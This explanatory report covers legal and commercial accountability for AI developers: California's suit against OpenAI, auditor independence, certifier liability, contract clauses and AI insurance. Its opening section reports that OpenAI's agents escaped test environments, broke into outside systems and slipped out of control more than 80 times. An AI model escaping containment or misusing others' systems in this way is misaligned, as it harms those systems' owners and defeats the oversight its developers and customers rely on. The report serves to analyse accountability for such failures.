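On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It was the first such suit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The case also tests whether a court will hold an AI company to its public statements about safety.

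The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments, and that these statements were "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also accuses the company of not following its own internal policies.

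Bonta brought two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. A company could face the second claim even if it had never made any promises about safety.

The first claim treats a safety promise as a statement that can deceive people, which differs from enforcing it as a promise. "We monitor our agents constantly" describes current practice, so logs can show that it was false when the company said it. It would be harder to prove deception with "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" if the company honestly meant it and later changed course in public. If the state wins on this point, developers will have good reason to be accurate about what they are doing now. They might improve their monitoring,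 or they might say less about it, which would leave buyers with less information.

OpenAI rejects the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

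Models from other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have also broken into outside systems during tests. That makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it doesn't address the allegation about what OpenAI told its customers. OpenAI's record on openness is mixed. It let METR and others investigate the attack and publish their findings, but Reuters notes that OpenAI and other AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

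OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A customer would have had no way to learn the number, which OpenAI disclosed in response to a legal demand. Investigators may not have learned much more. The complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigations.

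California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would come close to requiring the company to do what it had said it was already doing. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it acquired through unfair competition.

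Each defendant also faces a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for either. If it counted one misleading statement separately for each of a million customers, they would total $5bn across both defendants.

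A hospital can't count on receiving any of this, because penalties go to the government and the hospital isn't a party to the case. It might recover something if the court orders restitution and the hospital can show that the misleading statements caused it to lose money, but that would probably take years. In the meantime, it can use the complaint to decide which subjects OpenAI should be asked to cover with written assurances in its contract with the hospital.

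Other states are making related arguments about harm to users. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Those cases concern the product that customers use, so a hospital could learn more about its own position from a ruling in one of them than from a ruling on OpenAI's internal tests. In the California case, no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

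## Who pays the assessor, and who answers for a wrong verdict

California is suing OpenAI over the company's own public statements. When a hospital relies on an outside assessor instead, the developer has usually hired that assessor, who may owe the hospital nothing if the verdict is wrong.

### How a developer can get a lenient report without asking for one

Suppose a developer invites three firms to bid on an outside review of its safeguards. Two ask to examine the models that staff use internally, while the third is content with the public product. The developer hires the third for $500,000 because it is cheaper and quicker. While reading the logs, the firm notices that a filter was off for two staff releases and mentions this in its draft. The developer replies, correctly, that staff releases are outside the agreed scope. The firm hopes to win next year's review too, so it removes the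 passage. Nobody has lied and the final report is accurate, but a hospital relying on the report never learns that the filter was off.

The developer chose the assessor, set the scope, paid the fee and will decide whether to renew the contract. The choice matters even if every assessor is honest, because some are more lenient than others. If the three firms had false-pass rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, the hospital would face an average rate of 30% if the assessor were chosen at random, but 50% if the developer could guess which firm was the most lenient and chose it.

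### Four kinds of conflict

**Financial dependence.** Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment never depends on the findings, but point out that an assessor may still worry about losing future work. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An assessor with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each.

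An assessor that accepts no payment, like Transluce in its work with OpenAI, still needs the developer's permission to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may discourage unwelcome findings. It did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, and METR received broader access in October.

A firm that helped design a control has a reason to find that it works. For example, Goodfire helps OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour in its models, so it would be a poor choice to judge later whether the correction had succeeded. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

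**Personal ties.** Many people qualified to assess frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and some still own shares they can't easily sell. If an assessor holds $2m of a developer's shares, a report that lowers the company's value by 5% would cost her $100,000. Other assessors may hope to get a job at the developer.

A hospital can ask about all of these, but it has to rely on the answers. An experiment on factory pollution in India measured how much conflicts like these distort reports and tested whether different rules would help.

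### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant hires and pays. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

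Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
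3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors.

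| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% of readings | About 5% of readings |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of particle readings were above the limit, while the repeat checks found that 59% were. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

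The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, their false-pass rate fell from about 65% to about 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell at these plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but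 in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the checkers began colluding with the auditors.

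### What would work for AI

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the auditor measures, so both could also be used for AI audits. The Gujarat prices also suggest that buyers could check how much a developer paid for its audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lowest level of frontier audit costs at least $300,000, so a developer that paid $30,000 probably didn't get one.

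Repeat checks would work for some questions. A second team could rerun a biological weapons test on a saved copy of the model, or check the logs to see whether a filter was on. Repeating the work would not settle METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, because two careful teams might read the same evidence differently. A bonus for agreeing with the second team on such a question would give assessors a reason to guess what that team would conclude.

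Gujarat also had more people to draw on than frontier AI does. In the first year, 42 private firms did the audits, and the engineering colleges that checked their work never audited those plants themselves. Frontier AI has no separate group of checkers like this, except perhaps government testers. An assessor may also need months to understand a developer, so drawing a new one every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about a client.

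The plants cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI developer that receives a more honest report may change nothing if no customer or official acts on it.

Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with a few large firms than among Gujarat's small audit firms, but they doubt that it is enough to make assessors behave well. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

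### Proposed remedies and their costs

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10m to $50m by their estimate. They would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund and an independent non-profit run it, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. An independent manager would also help because the Forum represents companies the assessors would examine. If membership stayed voluntary, a company could leave after a bad report. The fund might also become the assessors' only important customer, and an assessor that annoyed the fund's managers could then lose all its work.

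Insurers, regulators or large customers could pay instead. If 300 hospitals shared a $500,000 assessment, each would owe about $1,700, but every hospital would be tempted to let the others pay and read the result anyway. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat.

Random or public assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. A serious objection from developers is that few organisations are competent to do this work and can be trusted with their secrets. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those in government. Random assignment could send a biology specialist to examine a monitoring system, or give model weights to a group with weak security. Theft of the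 weights could harm the public as well as the developer.

This is a good argument for a strict list of approved assessors, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose among them. Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence before they could enter the draw. A developer could keep the right to reject an assessor on security grounds, as long as it had to give its reasons to whoever assigned the assessor.

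Rotation and cooling-off periods are meant to limit personal ties between assessors and companies. Koivula and Tlaie would replace an assessor after a set time, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Each change means paying someone new to learn the same systems. Gujarat's old rules included rotation, and false reports were still common, so rotation is unlikely to be enough by itself. A cooling-off period bars people from assessing a company they recently worked for, which excludes some of the people who understand it best. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors to a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. They admit that the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

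Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. It could inspect assessors' work and revoke their accreditation. But it would need the same scarce experts as the assessors, and it would give another group access to secrets. Repeating one in five of the cheapest audits in full would raise the average cost of those audits by $60,000 to $120,000.

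The easiest remedy is for assessors to disclose the scope of their assessments and who set it, but disclosure doesn't give anyone a reason to choose a wider scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have defined them too narrowly to change employers' behaviour.

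### "Independent" in the White House Accord

The Accord requires none of these remedies. It calls for independent assessments but, as Desai objects, doesn't define independence or say how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore comply by hiring the firm that had designed its controls.

She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She runs Schellman, an assessment firm that would probably gain from such rules. She also praises the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC, and Schellman audits against AIUC's standard. Her objection is still correct, because nothing in the Accord would rule out the second developer's choice. Her remedy deserves more suspicion, because accreditation can keep out capable newcomers as well as bad assessors. She accepts that the standards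 must remain affordable for smaller developers.

### Can the hospital sue the assessor?

If the hospital buys a model because of a favourable report that turns out to be wrong, it may want the assessor to pay for its losses. It usually has no contract with the assessor, so it would have to rely on the law of negligent misrepresentation, which covers people who carelessly give others false information. The details vary by jurisdiction, but the hospital would generally have to show that the report was false, that a competent assessor would have avoided the mistake, that the assessor owed the hospital a duty of care, and that the hospital reasonably relied on the report and lost money as a result.

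The duty of care is often the hardest part of a negligence claim. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a company had lent money relying on a balance sheet that accountants had certified. The accountants had supplied 32 copies and knew that their client would show them to lenders, but they didn't know about this particular lender. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim, fearing that a single mistake could expose accountants to unlimited claims from strangers, but allowed a fraud claim to go ahead. Many American states now accept negligence claims from a limited group of people whom the report's author expected to rely on it for a particular kind of transaction. In England, the House of Lords decided in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used its annual accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

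A hospital therefore has a better chance of holding the assessor responsible for a wrong verdict if the report was written for prospective customers than if the hospital only read a summary on the developer's website. Many reports are restricted-use, meaning they name who may rely on them. Naming the developer's customers may help a hospital that has already signed with the developer but exclude one that is still deciding. The hospital should also read the confidentiality agreement it signs to obtain the report, because the agreement may release the assessor from any duty to the hospital.

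Careful wording also protects the assessor. "We examined 20 of 40 releases" remains true even if the developer broke its promise in one of the other 20. A buyer that wants a firmer legal claim against the assessor can ask for a reliance letter, in which the assessor accepts responsibility to that buyer, usually up to a fixed amount. The assessor may charge for the letter or refuse to give one.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

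The litigation over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows how such a claim can work when the victims suffered physical injury. Manufacturers need a certificate from an approved private body to sell breast implants in the European Union. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system for designing, making and checking implants, and to examine the design file. TÜV approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV had carried out 13 inspections by January 2010 and never recorded a breach.

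From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one in its approved file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants were prone to rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. The Associated Press reports that PIP went bankrupt and could not pay damages, so the women sought them from TÜV.

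TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). It later called the fraud "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018). But PIP's own records contained a clue. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, set out the criminal investigation's findings in its ruling of 25 May. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but did not fake purchases of the approved one. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during visits from November 2004 onwards.

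TÜV replied that spotting the gap would have been complicated, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said such a check made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion, and that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009.

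French courts disagreed for years. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable and ordered it to pay €3,000 provisionally to each of about 1,700 women. A Paris court found that another woman hadn't proved any fault, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. In July 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in the Toulon case, and the women faced having to repay the money. In January 2017, a second Toulon judgment awarded victims €3,000 each. That case concerned 20,000 victims in 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*.

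The European Union's Court of Justice set a common test in February 2017. A certifier must do whatever is necessary to find out whether a device meets the requirements if it has evidence that the device may not, but it has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. The Cour de cassation then annulled the 2015 decision and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court held TÜV partly liable in May 2021 but rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer complained in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel* (2021) that the Paris ruling contradicted both the European ruling and a decision four months earlier by the appeal court in Versailles.

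In May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been negligent. It agreed with the lower court in the larger case that a year without gel purchases was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed PIP's staff, who hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The auditors could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

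The lower court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the first audit that should have caught it was in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this contradictory and sent the question of how much TÜV owed to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two further rulings, in January and June 2024, that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

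### What the case means for AI assessors

An AI assessor could face a similar argument. Suppose it compares a developer's computing records with the developer's list of models and finds a large training run missing from the list, but asks no questions. If that run produced a dangerous model that the developer concealed, a French court might well treat the missing run like the missing gel. But TÜV certified products under a law that protects patients, and the women had physical injuries. A hospital that loses money after reading a voluntary review of a developer would have a harder case, especially in countries that limit claims by third parties. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names no outside assessor as a defendant.

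Liability would give assessors a reason to follow up warning signs, but it could also encourage them to look at less. TÜV's auditors were exposed to liability partly because they had checked the purchasing records. An assessor that agrees to examine only the public product will see fewer anomalies that it might later have to explain. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, which would leave careless auditors liable. For this to work, someone would first have to write down what good practice is.

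The Cour de cassation also held TÜV's French sister company liable for its own carelessness as a subcontractor. In the arrangement that Homewood and colleagues suggest, an accounting firm hires AI specialists, who may likewise be unable to leave all the blame with the lead auditor. The specialists may also be unable to pay damages. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. A hospital with a $10m loss could win against an assessor of that size and still recover little, unless the assessor had insurance that covered the claim.

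## Warranties, indemnities and insurance

An AI developer usually has much more money than its assessor, so a hospital with a $10m loss might recover more from the developer. But the largest developers' standard contracts promise little about safety and cap what a customer can recover.

### What developers promise in their contracts

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the service "as is". Anthropic doesn't promise that the model's answers are accurate or that the service will run without interruption. It warrants only that it is authorised to sign the contract and that doing so doesn't break its corporate rules. The customer must judge whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it before it is used.

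Anthropic indemnifies paying customers against intellectual property claims. If someone sues a customer alleging that the model's training data or output infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment. It won't pay if the claim arises because the customer altered the output or combined it with other technology. The indemnity also doesn't cover other kinds of claims, such as a patient's lawsuit against a hospital over a leaked record.

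For claims outside the indemnity, the terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that pays $50,000 a month could recover at most $600,000, even if Anthropic had been negligent. The terms also exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. The law may override these limits in some cases, such as fraud.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 offers somewhat more. OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". It gives a similar indemnity and sets a similar 12-month cap, but lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also agrees to follow a list of security measures, including keeping each customer's data logically separate. If it breaks that promise or leaks confidential information, the customer can also claim indirect losses, though normally within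 the cap.

The 12-month cap remains in the version dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's version for US government buyers, which officials approved in April 2026, has the same warranty and indemnity but also lifts the cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence. Google Cloud likewise promises to cover intellectual property claims over both training data and output.

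### Is the safety framework part of the contract?

Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's expressly requires the developer to follow its safety framework. Anthropic's contract lists the documents it incorporates, including the usage policy, data processing terms and price page, but not the Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer therefore can't claim breach of these terms merely because Anthropic departed from that policy.

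OpenAI's position is less clear because its agreement defines "Documentation" as whatever documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A lawyer for the hospital could argue that this includes the published framework. OpenAI could reply that documentation normally means instructions for using a product, and that a promise about testing unreleased models doesn't describe the service the hospital bought. OpenAI would probably win that argument, but it would have more difficulty if it had publicly described a filter on the hospital's own service and then removed it.

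OpenAI's customers can also leave if the company materially weakens its security measures as a whole. In the May 2025 version, they must give notice within five business days of the change, so a hospital could lose the right to leave before learning of the change. For government buyers, the five days start when they become aware of it. A private hospital could reasonably ask for the same wording.

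### Writing a safeguard into the contract

Suppose the hospital wants an AI agent to answer patients' messages. The developer advertises an outgoing filter that stops the agent from sending patient records to the wrong people. The hospital could make the filter a contractual duty with terms like these:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Duty | The filter checks every message the agent sends, and stops at least 99% of the forbidden messages in an agreed test |
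| Evidence | The developer provides the filter's logs every month, and an assessor chosen by the hospital can repeat the test twice a year |
| Notice | The developer gives 30 days' notice before weakening the filter, and reports any failure within 24 hours of discovering it |
| Remedy | The developer pays $2,000 for each day the filter is off without notice, plus the hospital's losses up to $10m |
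| Termination | The hospital can leave immediately after an undisclosed removal, with a refund of prepaid fees and 90 days' help in moving to another supplier |

Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, so the hospital would get almost nothing for a breach that harmed nobody without the daily payment. Courts in many places refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. The hospital could justify $2,000 by showing that having staff check the agent's messages by hand would cost about that much.

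The clause should also state that the costs of notifying patients and settling their claims are direct losses. Otherwise, the developer might argue that they are indirect and that the contract excludes them.

The hospital can add a promise from the safety framework to its contract in the same way, attaching a dated copy so that the developer can't change its duty by publishing a new version. But if the developer released a dangerous model to other customers, the hospital might have no loss to claim for. Its main remedies would then be a fixed payment and a right to end the contract.

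The hospital should check which document these terms belong in. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, terms printed on a customer's purchase order have no effect, but the order form takes priority over the rest of the contract. Anthropic accepts customer-specific changes only in a document signed by both sides. A small clinic that accepts the standard terms online is unlikely to get either company to negotiate.

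### Performance bonds

Even a well-written clause gives the buyer little protection if the developer can't pay. A performance bond, common in construction, is a promise by a bank or surety company to pay the buyer, up to a fixed amount, if the supplier fails to do what the contract requires. With a conditional bond, the buyer has to show that the supplier defaulted and how much the buyer lost as a result. With an on-demand bond, the bank pays when it receives a demand in the agreed form, and the buyer and supplier settle any dispute afterwards.

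A bank or surety that pays out on a bond normally recovers the money from the developer, so the bond's price depends heavily on whether the developer could repay it. A rich but careless developer might get a cheap bond, so the hospital shouldn't treat the bond as evidence that the developer's models are safe. The hospital also needs the filter clause first, because under the standard terms the developer might have no duty for the bond to secure.

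### Guarantees of model performance

The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, now under the name aiSure. In one version, a developer promises its customers a measurable result and agrees to compensate them if the model falls short, and Munich Re covers the cost of that compensation. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer examines how the developer built the model and uses past performance to estimate how often it will fail.

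For example, a company called Barker uses AI to value luxury assets that borrowers offer as collateral. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the lender the difference, and Munich Re covers Barker's liability under that warranty.

Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, offers AI providers up to €15m of such cover. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives some possible targets, including property valuations within 10% of the sale price and a tool that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent payments. If that tool caught 950 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, it would miss its target by 30. If each missed payment cost $400 and the guarantee covered the shortfall, the customer would receive $12,000.

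Notes to the podcast Data Science Conversations mention a 100% guarantee for detecting faults in solar panels. The software may still miss a fault, but the customer can expect compensation if it does.

Mosaic's cover doesn't pay for every AI failure. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under other policies. According to Emerj, Munich Re can't guarantee a model's performance outside the uses it has agreed with the provider. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, warn that the data a model receives in use may differ from its training data. For example, if the hospital opened a children's ward, a model assessed on adult records might perform worse there.

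Munich Re also sells policies to companies that use AI. These cover the companies' own losses or lawsuits against them, such as discrimination suits. Munich Re's *aiSure™* describes AI insurance as suited to frequent events that each cause a small loss. An insurer could use the same method to back the hospital's filter clause, because it can measure how many forbidden messages get through. But it would have little past performance to examine before backing a promise to pause development if safeguards fall behind.

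### Liability insurance and AI exclusions

Liability insurance pays claims that others bring against the policyholder. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is the policy most likely to cover a software supplier's mistakes. Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking and data breaches, while general liability insurance covers injury and damage to outsiders.

Older insurance policies often didn't mention AI, so policyholders could argue that AI losses were covered. This is known as "silent AI". According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, insurers have been replacing this silence with explicit exclusions and narrower wording. From January 2026, American insurers could add a standard exclusion for generative AI, written by the Insurance Services Office, to general liability policies. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that cyber policies don't usually cover AI errors such as defamatory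 answers, and that technology errors and omissions policies may not cover them either.

Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. CDO Magazine reports that Armilla's AI liability policy pays legal costs and damages when AI makes critical errors or fails to perform as intended. Armilla (2026) announced that the policy would cover up to $25m per organisation. According to Armilla, this is an aggregate limit, so it applies to all of a company's claims together. If 300 customers of one developer suffered losses at once and shared the $25m equally, each would get about $83,000.

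Armilla has also offered a warranty that pays when a chatbot operates outside agreed limits and causes a financial loss. Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners told GARP, an association of risk managers, that with ordinary errors and omissions insurance, the customer would have to sue the technology provider to collect on the policy.

AIUC certifies agents under AIUC-1 and also insures them. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's policies cover both customers and vendors when an agent causes harm, for example when a sales agent accidentally exposes customers' personal information. The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to have a policy backed by AIUC-1.

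A company with several policies can still have an uninsured loss. If an AI agent emails patient records to strangers, the cyber insurer may reject the claim as an AI error while the AI insurer rejects it as a data breach. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer sell a combined product with preset rules that assign breaches to Chaucer's cyber cover and AI-specific liability to Armilla's policy.

The hospital should read the policy wording before relying on any of this cover, because insurers decide claims on the wording, not on their advertisements. For example, Munich Re lists data leaks among the losses AI mistakes can cause, but Mosaic's product doesn't cover data breaches, leaving them to other insurance.

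### A $10m leak under each arrangement

Suppose the developer removes the promised filter to make the agent faster and tells nobody. After 100 days, the agent emails thousands of patients' records to the wrong people. The hospital spends $3m on investigating the leak and notifying patients, and $7m on settling their claims. It had paid the developer $600,000 over the previous year. The table shows what each arrangement might pay on its own, assuming the hospital has a $5m cyber policy. The last column assumes instead that no records leak and the hospital discovers the missing filter after 100 days.

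| Arrangement | After the $10m leak | Filter removed, no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms | Up to $600,000, if Anthropic broke a duty to protect data | Probably nothing, but the hospital can leave at any time |
| OpenAI's May 2025 terms | Up to $600,000, or possibly the full loss for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Probably nothing; the right to leave may have expired |
| Either developer's intellectual property indemnity | Nothing | Nothing |
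| The negotiated filter clause | $10m for the loss, plus $200,000 in daily payments | $200,000 and a right to leave |
| A $1m performance bond on that clause | Up to $1m if the developer doesn't pay | Up to $200,000 if the developer doesn't pay |
| A guarantee that the agent's answers are accurate | Nothing | Nothing |
| A guarantee of the filter's performance | Losses up to the limit, unless it excludes data breaches | Nothing, unless it sets a fixed payment |
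| The developer's liability insurance | What the developer owes, up to the limit, unless an exclusion applies | Probably nothing |
| The hospital's cyber insurance | Up to $5m, unless an AI exclusion applies | Nothing |
| General liability insurance with the generative AI exclusion | Nothing | Nothing |

With a standard contract and its own cyber policy, the hospital might recover $5.6m and bear the other $4.4m itself. The negotiated clause raises the cap in the formula for uncovered loss, but the hospital still depends on the developer to pay.

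A liability insurer generally pays only what the developer owes. If a hospital buys from a developer with a $25m policy but the contract caps the developer's liability at $600,000, the hospital normally can't collect more than that. It would need to negotiate a higher cap to benefit much from the insurance.

The developer's intent also affects how much the hospital can recover. If the developer knowingly removed the filter, OpenAI's wording might give the hospital a claim to the full $10m, but liability insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing. The hospital could then have a larger claim but have to rely on the developer's own money to pay it. OpenAI could afford to pay, but a start-up that built the agent on OpenAI's model might not be able to.

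The developer might also blame the hospital. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for supervising its agentic features and for what those features do and share on their behalf. A filter clause should therefore explicitly override those terms. If patients sued the developer instead, the hospital could have to indemnify it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both make customers cover some claims about data they provide. Anthropic's terms reduce that duty to the extent that Anthropic broke the contract or the law.

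If no records leak, the hospital can collect only the daily payment, and only if it learns from the logs or the assessor's repeat test that the filter is gone.

### The case for compulsory insurance

Under some proposals, licensed private verifiers would check frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. The Institute proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk has money at stake.

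An auditor usually keeps its fee even if its verdict is wrong, but an insurer that is too lenient loses money. If an insurer sells $100m of cover and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year when the true figure is 3%, its annual premium will be $2m too low. A developer can still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer should eventually lose money and raise its prices. AIUC tries to use this incentive by charging less for safer agents.

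The insurance would have to be compulsory because a developer that would go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay. If the law required developers to have insurance before a release, an insurer could also stop the release by refusing to insure it.

Insurers would still have to hire examiners for the models from the same small group of experts, but the insurer, not the developer, would choose and pay them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this could matter a great deal, although it didn't test central payment on its own.

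This cover would be much harder to price than car insurance. Limited historical data is a difficulty even for ordinary models, according to the Data Science Conversations notes on Munich Re's AI business, and catastrophes are much rarer than ordinary model failures. A developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year would still have a 35% chance of going ten years without one, and an insurer could then easily mistake its annual risk for 1%.

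Proponents can reply that insurers also use inspections, tests and expert estimates when past claims are scarce. These methods would help with ordinary safeguards. For catastrophic risks, though, insurers would have the same problem as other assessors when models behave differently under test, because a financial stake would motivate them to try harder but wouldn't give them better tests.

AI may also cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals for $10m each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim this year. The expected cost is $10m. If the claims are independent, the insurer has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of paying more than $50m. If the hospitals all use the same model and any fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1bn. Munich Re faces this accumulation risk when several clients use similar foundation models.

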